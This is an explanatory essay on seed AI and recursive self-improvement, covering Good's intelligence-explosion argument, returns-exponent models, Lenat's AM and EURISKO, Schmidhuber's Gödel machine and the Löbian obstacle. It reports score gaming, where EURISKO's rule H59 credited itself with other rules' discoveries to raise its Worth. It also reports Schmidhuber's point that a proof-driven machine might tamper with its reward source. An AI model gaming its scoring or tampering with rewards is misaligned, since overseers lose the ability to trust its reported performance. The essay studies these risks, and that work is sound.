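# Seed AI and recursive self-improvement: small steps, radical redesign, and whether one system would pull ahead of all rivals

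## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

A seed AI is a program that can understand and improve its own design, so that each version is better than the last at making the next. The American AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term. Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, is the wider process in which AI systems improve AI systems and the improved ones do the next round of work better. It doesn't require any single program to edit its own files. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Ord (2026) also counts an AI that builds an entirely new system, and even cases in which people still do almost all the work. He notes that AI companies increasingly talk of having each system do more to design and build its successor.

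Some people expect recursive self-improvement to cause runaway growth that carries AI far past human ability within months or years, and they expect the first system that begins improving itself to leave every rival behind. Others expect a useful speed-up that fades.

### Good's argument and its missing step

The case for runaway self-improvement usually starts from one paragraph by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Luke Muehlhauser (writing as lukeprog, 2012) traces the idea to lectures the mathematician John von Neumann gave in 1949. Von Neumann described a critical size above which automata could build others more complex than themselves, and below which they could build only simpler ones. Good sketched his own version in 1959 and gave it its lasting form in 1965.

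*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines. Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

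Two steps in the argument are unstated. One is the repetition, which the philosopher Chalmers (2010) spells out in *The Singularity*. If people designed a machine that is a better designer than they are, then it can design something more intelligent than anything people can design, and therefore more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and to the one after that.

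The other is the step from "better" to "explosion". A machine that can design a better machine may be able to design only a slightly better one. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% rise in intelligence that yields a 5% rise in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Compounded, these gains never exceed about 21% of the starting level, so there is no explosion even though every machine designs a better one, as Good said.

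Good's argument therefore needs the extra assumption that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and thinks it is the best point for an opponent to attack. He says it could fail if intelligence has an upper limit, if returns diminish, or if more intelligent systems are not better designers. He replies that the thesis only has to hold for one type of system, over enough steps (a hundred, say) to reach an intelligence far above the human level.

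That is still a demanding condition. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) objects that fast growth today does not show that growth will stay fast while intelligence rises by many orders of magnitude, and that a claim this large needs strong evidence. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) similarly dispute Good's word "unquestionably", because an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some input that AI cannot supply limits the process. Whether returns are high enough is an empirical question that Good's definition cannot settle.

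In another respect, Good assumed more than he needed to. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) points out that an AI could be very good at computer science, and so at building AI, without yet being much good at charming or manipulating people. Natural selection produced human minds even though it had no foresight. A seed AI can therefore start from modest ability. Chalmers weakens the assumption more formally by replacing "intelligence" with any capacity that helps to create systems with more of that capacity, and he suggests programming ability as a candidate. The weaker premise has a drawback, because growth in programming ability matters to the rest of the world only to the extent that other abilities rise with it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore allow for a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI rapidly gets better at optimising AI while its usefulness in the wider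 economy does not keep pace.

### Returns as an exponent

Economists commonly write the assumption about returns as a power in an equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the AI system's ability, dA/dt is how fast it grows, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The returns exponent, r, expresses how strongly present ability feeds into further growth. A system with twice the ability improves twice as fast when r is 1, less than twice as fast when r is below 1, and more than twice as fast when r is above 1.

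The difference is easiest to see in the doubling times. Under this equation, each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If the first takes two years, the next ones run as follows.

| Returns exponent | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Time to reach 16 times the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years | 16 years | 30 years |
| r = 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 8 years |
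| r = 2 | 2 years | 1 year | 6 months | 3 months | 3 years 9 months |

When r is 1, growth is exponential but can still be slow. Thorstad calculates that a quantity growing at 2% a year takes almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. When r is 2, the doubling times never total more than four years, however many doublings one counts, so the curve heads for infinity at the four-year mark. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described this sequence in 1985, imagining AI researchers that run on the chips they improve. As Ord summarises it, each doubling of computing speed doubles the speed of the researchers and halves the wait for the next doubling.

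*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) gives a toy model of where the exponent might come from, in which the research workforce grows while new ideas get harder to find. A fixed stock of computers runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same computers run two researchers. The easy ideas are now gone, and the next doubling takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The doubling after that takes eighteen papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing.

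Change one number and the result flips. If the second doubling takes three papers instead of six, two researchers finish in a month and a half, and if the requirement goes on rising by only half each time, every doubling is quicker than the last. The curve then reaches infinity after eight months. Research gets harder in both versions; what matters is whether the difficulty of the next doubling grows faster or slower than the workforce. In terms of the equation above, the fading case has an exponent of about 0.4 and the runaway case one of about 1.4. (Eth and Davidson use the letter r for a different quantity, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all research done so far. Its value differs from that of the returns exponent, but for both the dividing line is 1.)

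Nobody in the field seems to expect a real quantity to become infinite, and Ord reads the equation's vertical asymptote as a date before which something outside the model must take over. Thorstad recalls a famous 1960 model, fitted to the accelerating growth of world population, that predicted an infinite population in 2026, but growth slowed long before then.

The exponent also depends on what A measures. A quantity that goes 1, 2, 4, 8 grows exponentially, while its base-2 logarithm goes 0, 1, 2, 3 and grows linearly, so the same history gives r = 1 on one scale and r = 0 on the other. Chalmers concedes that some rescaling of this kind will defeat the argument for an explosion on almost any measure. Several recent models avoid this problem by using A for the computational efficiency of AI, which researchers can measure, instead of its intelligence. Ord objects that such models describe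 an explosion in the amount of AI labour but not the growth of intelligence itself.

### Three claims

Good's paragraph runs together several predictions that call for different evidence.

The loop closes when AI can do the work of improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues consider this threshold met when AI can autonomously make technical improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at the same cost. They add that a company could meet this threshold and still employ people, because of regulation or because new methods spread slowly.

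The loop accelerates when progress keeps speeding up while human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. Inputs must be held fixed because a company that hires twice the staff and buys four times the chips will probably make faster progress whether or not its AI is driving the change. Progress that speeds up with fixed inputs is usually called self-sustaining acceleration, and it corresponds to a returns exponent above 1. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for the extreme case in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time, while Good used the phrase more loosely for any runaway of this kind.

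One system pulls ahead when its lead over every rival grows until none can close it.

Suppose two laboratories hand all their research to AI systems, one a week before the other, so the loop has closed in both. If successive doublings take two months, then three, then four and a half, neither loop accelerates. If they take two months, then one and a half, then a little over one, both accelerate, but one laboratory may or may not pull ahead. The two stay close throughout if researchers change employers, papers are published and each laboratory copies the other's advances within days, but the week's head start may grow into a wide gap if nothing passes between them.

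Yudkowsky gives real examples of a leader that did not pull far ahead and of one that did. Knowledge builds on knowledge, but the leading national economy has not left all others far behind, because inventions cross borders and poorer countries can import them cheaply. Human ancestors did leave chimpanzees behind, because useful mutations in one line could not spread to the other. A developer can also take the lead without a self-improvement loop by outspending its rivals on chips, so the existence of a leader is weak evidence for either of the other claims.

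### How developers make a model

The systems in question are now mostly large language models, programs that produce text, including computer code. Their developers begin with an architecture, the layout of an artificial neural network. The network's behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, the network predicts the next word or word fragment in a large body of text, and a learning algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to reduce the errors. This can take months for a leading model. Shorter rounds of training, known as fine-tuning, then adapt the model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Throughout, the developers also choose settings, such as how large each adjustment should be.

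In ordinary use, the weights don't change after training, and the developer runs many copies of the model at once. Eth and Davidson estimated in early 2025 that the computers needed to train a leading model could afterwards run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it. Each copy runs within a scaffold, or harness, which is an ordinary program that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. A scaffold can solve problems that the model could not solve alone, for example by letting the model use a web browser or by chaining several models together.

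AI researchers train trial models to learn which ideas help. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. An AI system that takes over the research will need experiments too, which is one reason why cheap and plentiful AI labour may not be enough.

Models improve because developers use more computing power and data, or because they use better software. One common measure of software's contribution is algorithmic efficiency, or how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level of ability. A simple way to measure this is to track the computing power needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Algorithmic progress had cut that requirement by a factor of 700 by 2026.

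### The depth, gain and duration of a self-change

An AI system trying to improve itself or its successor could change any of these parts. Changes to settings and the scaffold are shallow, changes to the trained weights are deeper, and changes to the learning method or the architecture are deeper still. An incremental change alters one part and leaves the rest in place. A radical self-redesign replaces the learning method or the architecture, or starts again with a new system. Ord also includes hardware, where AI might design better chips or better ways of making them.

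Depth is a poor measure of progress, because small changes to a design can produce large gains. GPT-3 was essentially GPT-2 with far more computing power and data, as Eth and Davidson observe, but GPT-2 mostly babbled, while GPT-3 could hold a conversation and write working code. A scaffold that gives a model its first tools can also add a great deal without changing its weights.

A deep change can improve the whole system much less than it improves one part. Suppose training consists of two processes that cost the same, and a redesign cuts the cost of one to a hundredth while leaving the other unchanged. The total cost of training then falls by just under half. Cunningham and colleagues expect this pattern to be common. They expect AI to help more with some parts of the work than with others, and progress to come in spurts that stall when the less improved part becomes the bottleneck.

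The duration of a step also varies independently. A change to the scaffold may take an afternoon to write and test, whereas a new architecture needs a training run before anyone knows how well it works. The time one turn of the loop takes, which Ord calls the generation time, also limits what kinds of growth are possible. Gain and duration together determine the pace, so a loop that doubles ability in one month gives the same growth over a year as one that quadruples it in two. Small steps can therefore add up to more than a large one. A 5% gain every week compounds to more than twelvefold in a year, which is more than a redesign that takes the whole year and triples ability. This assumes that there is always another 5% to find, but some parts of a system have a limit. Code that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can improve by a factor of two at most, however many weeks an AI spends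 on it.

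## The first self-modifying programs and the seed AI proposal, 1976–2002

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, built two early programs directly relevant to whether software can get better at improving itself. AM, short for Automated Mathematician, was his 1976 doctoral project. EURISKO, which he began the same year, could also revise the rules it used to make discoveries. Both programs used definitions and rules written in Lisp rather than neural networks. Lisp is a programming language that makes it easy for one piece of code to take apart and reassemble another.

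### AM's route to arithmetic

AM stored each mathematical idea as a record with labelled slots for its definition, examples and other details. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that Lenat supplied 115 ideas from set theory, the study of collections of objects. He also gave AM about 250 heuristics, rules of thumb that usually help but aren't guaranteed to work. One was to look for examples of any new idea, and another was to broaden an idea that had too few. AM kept an agenda, a list of small tasks ranked by how promising they looked, with reasons for each. It took the top task, ran the rules that applied, and added any new ideas to its records and any new tasks to the agenda.

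Very few of the lists AM compared were equal, for instance, so it loosened the definition of equality and arrived at "has the same length as". Another rule then replaced every element of a list with the same symbol, which made any two lists of the same length identical. A row of three such symbols can stand for the number three, and Lenat named the new idea "Numbers".

*Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) describes how AM then reached the primes. Some factorisations of a number, though not most, have just two factors. AM put these in a separate category, looked for the numbers that belonged to it, and so found the primes. It then restricted addition to primes, found that the sums covered the even numbers, and proposed Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. Lenat's *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (1977) reports that in one hour AM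 rediscovered hundreds of common concepts, along with theorems such as the unique factorisation of numbers into primes.

After about 200 discoveries, AM's new ideas began to get worse. It defined numbers that were both odd and even, and the share of its new ideas that were any good fell from 62.5% to under 10%. Lenat concluded that his heuristics suited sets but not the number theory that AM had moved into. When he added some new heuristics by hand, the share of good ideas rose slightly.

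How much of this was AM's own work is open to dispute. Haase notes that AM produced only rows of symbols, and that Lenat connected them to numbers when he named them. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) complained that the techniques behind AM's impressive performance were obscure. Lenat conceded that AM did poorly at finding anything both useful and new to mankind.

### Rules that rewrite rules

To address AM's decline, Lenat stored EURISKO's heuristics in the same kind of record as the ideas they worked on, so that the program could apply its heuristics to the heuristics themselves. Each record had a Worth score between 0 and 1000, which rose or fell with experience. Lenat (1983) describes one such change from start to finish in *EURISKO*.

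EURISKO had a rule for trying a broader version of any operation that had worked many times. Rule H12 had such a record, so a task to broaden it went on the agenda. EURISKO's rules had a quick test of whether they might apply and a slower test of whether they did. When EURISKO reached the task, a third rule examined H12's quick test, which joined its conditions with AND. EURISKO made a copy with OR instead, so that any one of the conditions was enough.

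The copy passed the quick test much more often than the original but passed the slow test no more often, so the extra passes were all false alarms. EURISKO deleted the copy and wrote several new rules, any of which would have prevented the mistake. One banned replacing AND with OR in a rule's tests, another banned any broadening of the quick test, and a third banned any change to the main connective of a slot. These bans were so broad that they were likely to block some good changes too, so EURISKO followed each ban only some of the time and recorded how the ban performed. The first ban and a variant of the second became permanent.

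This is a very small example of recursive self-improvement. A failed change to one rule left EURISKO better at changing rules, because it had learned to avoid one kind of bad edit.

Larger gains were rare. EURISKO spent 500 hours on elementary mathematics, considered about 1,000 new concepts and found 200 of them interesting. Of these, 11 were valuable new heuristics and 7 were useful new kinds of slot. Lenat regretted that it had devised no powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory.

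EURISKO also edited some of its own code. Lisp has a fast, strict test of whether two things are the same and a slower, more general one. EURISKO inferred from examples that the first was a special case of the second, and swapped one for the other in parts of its program. Most of the swaps were useless or introduced bugs, but a few were improvements. The program's control code decides what to work on and which rules to run. Lenat had made this code editable so that EURISKO could improve it, but he reports that the attempts "always resulted in bugs". He attributed this to the program's inadequate mastery of programming and of models of learning.

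### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO's best-known success came in a science-fiction war game called Traveller. Players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of up to about 100 ships and make some 50 choices about each ship, such as its armour, engines and weapons. Lenat added 146 concepts from the game by hand. EURISKO then designed fleets, simulated battles between them, and wrote rules that would favour the winner's design over the loser's. Energy guns, for example, started with a Worth of 500. Enough armour to resist them was cheap, so fleets that carried them kept losing and the guns' Worth fell to 100.

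After some 10,000 simulated battles, EURISKO had a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Nearly all the human players entered fleets of about 20 large ships, each with one enormous gun. In a typical battle, EURISKO had 46 ships left after four exchanges of fire, and its opponent had one. Lenat won the 1981 national tournament with this fleet. The organisers then changed the rules to remove the loopholes it had used, and he won again in 1982 with a different fleet. By his account, they told him they would end the tournaments if he won a third time.

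Lenat helped by going through the night's results each morning, deleting heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding those he liked. He credited himself with 60% of the win and EURISKO with 40%, and said neither could have won alone. These percentages are his impression, since he reports no run without the daily culling. But EURISKO came up with all the innovative designs, many of which exploited quirks in the rules. For instance, a hit on a ship's crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

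EURISKO could design a winning fleet without becoming a better designer. The second tournament is stronger evidence than the first that it did improve, because most of its general heuristics still applied after the rules changed. One of them, which recommended solutions that are nearly but not quite extreme, helped EURISKO quickly design a ship with practically no defences. That ship filled a key role in the 1982 fleet.

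### The rule that credited itself

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO wrote, H59, soon reached a Worth of 999, nearly the maximum. Lenat was excited but couldn't see what it was doing so well, so he monitored it. He found that it was adding its name to the list of discoverers after other rules produced a highly rated conjecture. The scoring system rewarded discoverers, so H59's Worth rose although it had discovered nothing.

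This was hard to prevent, because the rules had access to all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. He eventually set aside a small protected core that the rest of the program could not modify. Another synthesised rule called for EURISKO to eliminate all machine-made heuristics because they were terrible. That rule was itself machine-made, and it happened to be among the first that EURISKO eliminated.

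H59 matters for any self-improving system that selects changes by a score. A program can raise its score by doing better work or by interfering with how the score is calculated, and interfering may be easier.

### Why progress stalled

In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown (1984) acknowledge that the step from AM to EURISKO proved much harder than anyone had realised. Lenat had expected it to be simple because AM made discoveries about sets by applying heuristics to them, so a similar program ought to make discoveries about heuristics in the same way. Lenat and Brown also write that the attempt showed why AM had worked.

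Their explanation concerns representation, the form in which a program writes down what it knows. AM was making small edits to short pieces of Lisp. Its definition of a set of sets amounted to "a set whose members are all sets". Replacing "set" with "list" gives "a list whose members are all lists", which is also a sensible idea. Lisp expresses elementary mathematics so compactly that a random small edit often produces something meaningful. As AM built ideas out of earlier ideas, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and small edits mostly produced nonsense.

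Heuristics were less suited to small edits from the start, because some of their conditions or actions ran to more than a page of code. Over six years Lenat broke them up into dozens of specialised slots, and the average piece of code in a slot shrank from 60 lines to 3. Small edits then began to produce useful rules again. EURISKO also learned to add some slots itself. For example, when the list of parts in its circuit designs grew unwieldy, it divided the list into gates, wires and other components. But people did most of the redesign of how the program stored its rules, and that redesign was what allowed the project to progress. EURISKO's own incremental changes worked only within the structure Lenat had prepared for them.

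Haase, who rebuilt much of AM and EURISKO at MIT as a program called Cyrano, found a second obstacle. If a program starts with 100 ideas and a few ways of combining them in pairs, each way yields at most 10,000 combinations. To go further, the program must be able to use the results of one round in the next. The rule that gave AM its numbers did not meet this condition, and AM used it only once. The rule could recognise only a few simple patterns in lists, and it turned the lists into rows of identical symbols, which left it no structure to work on.

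These explanations fit the evidence, but most were worked out after the fact. Lenat admits that he drew his criteria for a promising field from the same successes and failures he uses them to explain. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had run the follow-up experiments to find out what caused its results. Other researchers could not easily run such experiments on EURISKO because Lenat kept its source code private. According to White_Flame (2023), in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO (+Traveller?) found in public archives*, the code surfaced only after his death, and a user has since run EURISKO with almost no changes.

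Lenat's own response was to give programs far more knowledge. The first principle in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat, 1987) is that a program must know a great deal about its world to perform a complex task well. He designed his next project, Cyc, to supply such knowledge, and originally meant it to assist EURISKO.

### Yudkowsky's seed

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, draws a different lesson, complaining that the field treated EURISKO as a failed hypothesis when it could have reused the program's self-modifying heuristics as a tool. He thinks the heuristics could do small optimisations, such as tuning parameters, even in an AI of quite different design. He praises AM and EURISKO for "significant and unprecedented results", though he allows that Lenat may have mildly exaggerated them. Yudkowsky (1999) had already defended the phrase "seed AI"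 on a mailing list, against a correspondent who compared the idea to the evolution of life.

He did not think that such tools would add up to a mind. In his view, intelligence has no single essence and depends on many specialised parts that need one another. The seed must therefore contain a full set of parts from the beginning, primitive but already designed to work together. He sorted them into five levels: code, sensory modalities (the machinery for handling a kind of input, as vision does), concepts, thoughts and deliberation. The result might be a "complete but imbecilic mind" that could then help to build the rest.

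The programmers do the most at the beginning, when they have to choose the components and make them fit without any machine intelligence to help. Yudkowsky contrasts them with natural selection, which keeps a change only if it brings an immediate advantage. He gives the example of an eye that needs five separate genes. If each gene occurs independently in a fifth of the population, only one individual in 3,125 has all five, so evolution can add a part only where the parts it depends on are already common. A designer can foresee the finished eye and build all five parts together.

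Yudkowsky also uses this contrast to explain when small steps suffice. Methods such as neural networks and simulated evolution can solve a problem if a gradual enough path of improvements leads to the solution and there is enough computing power to follow it. A bottleneck arises where no single change helps. Evolution can get past it only after the missing parts have appeared for other reasons, and Yudkowsky thinks human general intelligence arose this way, after a long accumulation of abilities that were not general. A planner can get past the same bottleneck with what he calls a "coordinated upgrade", several new components designed for each other and installed at once. Part of the upgrade may be useless until a later part is added.

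A seed AI that acquired this foresight could plan such upgrades to itself. It would also have better access to its own workings than people have to theirs. People can remember a birthday party, as Yudkowsky puts it, but not the hippocampus storing the memory, whereas a program can read its own code. But a seed AI also has to understand its design before rewriting it, because a coordinated upgrade requires knowing what each part does for the others.

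Yudkowsky was wary of simplifying a complex mind. He cited evidence that the brain's machinery for recognising faces, which looks like a human peculiarity that an AI could do without, also helps people acquire other kinds of fine visual expertise. He was writing about programmers who simplify the human design, but the point applies equally to a seed AI that redesigns its whole architecture, since it too could discard something whose purpose it had misunderstood.

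### The proposal against EURISKO's record

Yudkowsky's design directly addresses EURISKO's blind edits. EURISKO replaced AND with OR without considering the purpose of the test, and the change proved pointless only after it was tried. A system that represented the test's purpose could have rejected the edit without trying it. It could also have changed several slots together, which might have made some edits work that failed on their own.

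But the proposal depends on skill at programming, which EURISKO most lacked. Lenat blamed the bugs in its control code on a poor grasp of programming and learning, and an "imbecilic" mind would presumably have the same trouble. Until it became a competent programmer, people would have to do the difficult redesigns, as Lenat did when he divided up the slots. LessWrong's later definition, *Seed AI*, has a program that starts with minimal intelligence rewrite its source code "without human intervention". Nothing in EURISKO's record supports that version. The record fits better with people and the program working together for a long time, and it leaves open whether the program's share of the work would keep growing.

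The seed design also needs a way to tell whether a change has helped. Traveller made this possible because a simulated battle took between 2 and 30 minutes and usually had a winner, but general intelligence has no rulebook to simulate. Lenat also found that testing a rule took about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, since the program might have to create and test a dozen concepts to see what the rule was worth. A change to the architecture affects all the rules at once, so a fair test of it could take much longer still. Foresight reduces the number of changes worth testing, but it doesn't reduce the effort each test takes.

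Understanding alone would not remove the incentive to cheat, since a program that understood its scoring system could exploit it more skilfully than H59 did. Lenat's protected core blocked H59's particular trick, but it also prevented the program from modifying that part of itself. A seed AI free to redesign everything would lack this protection, and adding a protected core would limit what it could improve. Yudkowsky addressed the question of an AI's goals separately in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), which sets out to describe an architecture for a benevolent AI.

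## Large proved rewrites or small tested changes, 2003–2018

EURISKO judged changes by trying them, and H59 rose to the top by exploiting the program's scoring. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss AI institute IDSIA, proposed a program that would rely on proof instead of trial. It could rewrite any part of itself, or all of it at once, as soon as it had proved that the rewrite was worth making. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves. Nobody has built a full version.

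Other researchers considered proof impractical and preferred many small changes, each tested in use. The two sides disagree about how a system should choose changes to itself, but the method also affects how large those changes can safely be.

### How a Gödel machine works

The machine starts with two programs that run side by side. One is an ordinary problem solver, perhaps a poor one, that deals with the outside world. The other, a proof searcher, looks for a replacement program and a proof that switching to it is worthwhile.

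"Worthwhile" depends on a utility function, a formula for how well the machine can expect to do. In the standard version, this is the total reward it can expect between the present time t and the end of its life, T:

u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, and E is the average over possible futures. Time passes during the proof search, so a long search reduces the reward.

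The searcher needs premises before it can prove anything about u. The designers therefore supply axioms that describe the hardware, the cost of each operation, the rules of probability, the utility function, the machine's own initial code and whatever they know about its surroundings. The searcher runs many short programs, each of which writes a candidate replacement and builds a proof one line at a time. Such a program can add a line only by copying an axiom, recording something it has observed in the machine's memory, or applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, so it cannot produce an invalid proof. The machine switches when the last line of a proof has this form:

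u(switch to the replacement now) > u(keep the current program and go on searching)

The replacement then takes control. It can overwrite the problem solver, the proof searcher, the axioms and even the utility function.

A new utility function must be provably better according to the old one. This rules out the crudest version of H59's trick, a rewrite that makes the formula return larger numbers. The reward signal has no such protection. Rewards come from outside the machine, so if it could prove that tampering with their source would increase them, it would have a proof in favour of tampering. Schmidhuber mentions tasks in which the machine does best by triggering a "pleasure center" forever, and notes that it might then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

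### Why it need not get stuck

Hill-climbing means keeping only the changes that raise a program's score. It can leave the program at a local optimum, where every change it might try next would lower the score, although a very different program would do better. A Gödel machine can escape a local optimum because a single rewrite may replace the whole program, so it doesn't have to pass through worse versions.

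Schmidhuber's "Global Optimality Theorem" addresses the risk that the machine could accept a mediocre rewrite that shuts out a better one. The right-hand side of the inequality above already includes every replacement the searcher would find later if it carried on. If one of those were worth waiting for, the right-hand side would be larger and the machine could not prove the inequality from true axioms. The argument extends to later rewrites because u accounts for the rewards lost if a change makes the searcher worse at finding future improvements.

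The guarantee is narrower than the word "global" suggests. It compares a rewrite with what this particular searcher would find in the time left, not with the best program that could exist. And if the axioms misdescribe the hardware or the world, the machine can prove that a harmful rewrite is beneficial.

The theorem does not favour large rewrites either, and Schmidhuber expects that limited ones will often be easier to prove useful. He imagines a machine with an empty fridge half an hour before the shops close. It has no time to work out the best route, but it can easily prove that leaving now is better than staying hungry, so it makes that one small change to its plans and postpones the rest. Similarly, it can prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the brief time required, without calculating its lifetime reward with or without the change. He thinks the machine will usually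 speed up parts of its proof searcher and seldom abandon it. The design permits total self-redesign, but it would probably still begin with incremental changes.

### What proof costs

The search can be extremely slow. It starts with no information about which proof-writing programs are promising, so it gives short ones more time than long ones. If the programming language has ten instructions, each extra instruction divides a program's share of the time by ten. A program of 20 instructions then gets one part in 10^20 of the time. If that program needs one second to write its proof, the search takes roughly 10^20 seconds, or three trillion years.

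This factor stays the same however hard the proof is, so computer scientists can ignore it and still call the search optimal. Schmidhuber hopes the machine will reduce the delay by rewriting its own searcher, but the original searcher has to find that rewrite first. He ends by asking which theorems designers should supply as extra axioms so that the machine doesn't have to prove them. A stronger theorem prover would also shorten the search.

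It would not help with the other drawback, that the machine misses any improvement it cannot prove. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and some of those may concern useful rewrites. Other useful rewrites may have proofs too long for the machine's memory or lifetime. Schmidhuber is untroubled by this because "humans cannot do much either" if no proof exists.

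That reply is too quick, since people often adopt changes that they cannot prove useful. AI developers find out whether a new architecture writes better code by training a trial model and looking at the results, not by deriving the answer from axioms. A Gödel machine could do something similar, because it works with expected rewards and might prove that an experiment is worth running. But it would need axioms that give the probabilities of the outcomes, and for a new learning method those are usually unknown.

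### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

Another difficulty arises when the successor will also act on proofs. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The work was developed partly at workshops of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded. The most straightforward design for such agents runs into a problem the paper named the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb.

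Suppose a parent agent takes an action only if it can prove from a set of axioms T that the action is safe. It is trying to build a child agent that follows the same rule with the same axioms. The child may be faster or better informed, so the parent cannot list everything the child will do. It has to show in general that the child will act only on a proof of safety, and that whatever T proves safe is safe.

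Write □P for "T proves P". For each action, the parent must then prove □P → P, where P is the statement that the action is safe. Löb's theorem is short:

If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

T can therefore prove that its own proofs of P are reliable only if it can already prove P. To trust the child in general, the parent would have to prove every possible action safe, including the dangerous ones. This is impossible if T is sound, so the parent cannot approve the child by this argument, even though the child's standards are no lower than its own.

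The Gödel machine seems to face the same problem. If a rewrite keeps the proof searcher, part of its value comes from later rewrites, which the new program will make because it has proved from the axioms that they are useful. To count the full value of those later rewrites, the machine would have to show that whatever can be proved from its axioms is true.

Each way round the obstacle gives something up:

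- The child can use weaker axioms than the parent, because a stronger system can prove a weaker one sound. Each generation then loses some power of proof, and a finite stack of systems runs out after a finite number of generations.
- The parent can prove one specific fact about the child, for instance that it never writes to a protected file. Programmers prove facts of this kind routinely, but they fall well short of general trust in the child's judgement.
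- The agents can reason with probabilities instead of certainties. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that the obstacle does not apply to such agents. Armstrong did not show that they would in fact approve their successors, and Demski, Hsia and Rapoport sketch basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

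Trusting successors too readily is also a risk. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) includes the "procrastination paradox" in its survey of obstacles. If making a change later is as good as making it now, a system can postpone the change at every step and never make it. The Gödel machine's strict inequality gives it no reason to act in such a tie, but there is no tie when delay reduces the expected reward.

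### Changes tested by experience

Schmidhuber had earlier worked on self-modifying programs that relied on tests. These programs used the success-story algorithm, which lets a learning program modify itself, including the way it makes modifications. From time to time, the algorithm undoes any modification that has not been followed by a lasting rise in the rate of reward. It measures the rate from each modification up to the present, so a modification also gets credit for later improvements it made possible. According to Schmidhuber, such programs solved a complex task solely by modifying themselves, and the task had far more possible states than most in the literature.

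He nevertheless thought the Gödel machine more powerful in theory, because some behaviour cannot be tested in time. If a plan's value depends on a whole lifetime of rewards, a machine that tested the plan would have no time left to use the result, but a proof might establish the plan's value in advance.

Eric Nivel and Kristinn Thórisson, by contrast, insisted that a program must program itself by experiment, because proofs of correctness are intractable, as Yampolskiy reports. In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013), their group modelled a self-improving system on an autocatalytic set, a collection in which each member can be produced by others. Such a system can maintain and update itself piece by piece. It needs "reflectivity", the ability to analyse and rewrite its own structure, but its autonomy is bounded because it cannot modify some of its elements. Lenat had protected a core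 of EURISKO in the same way.

In 2016 Schmidhuber himself joined Thórisson and Bas Steunebrink in writing *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, which argued for growing a system through small additions tested against experience. They complained that the debate over proof had neglected how a system comes up with a good modification in the first place. EURISKO's record supports them, since perfect checking would have rejected its bad edits faster but would not have produced better ones.

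### Turchin's levels of self-improvement

Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, make a case for small changes that doesn't depend on the difficulty of proof. They divide self-improvement into four levels (hardware, learning, code and goals), with around 30 sublevels where an AI could improve itself. They expect returns to diminish quickly at each sublevel, but gains at different sublevels could multiply. If each of 30 sublevels yielded only 10% and the gains multiplied fully, the total improvement would be more than seventeenfold. In practice, some gains would overlap and bottlenecks would waste others. But if Turchin and Denkenberger are even roughly right, an AI could become much more capable without improving its ability to improve itself, and they think this could be enough for a mild form of superintelligence.

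They distinguish evolutionary from revolutionary self-improvement and predict that an AI will prefer the evolutionary kind, partly because of time pressure. An AI with a rival that spends all its time on the task at hand may want only a little self-optimisation, which is quicker and more predictable. They also warn of an "optimization trap", in which further self-improvement promises such large gains that the AI either never returns to its original problem or destroys itself while trying to improve.

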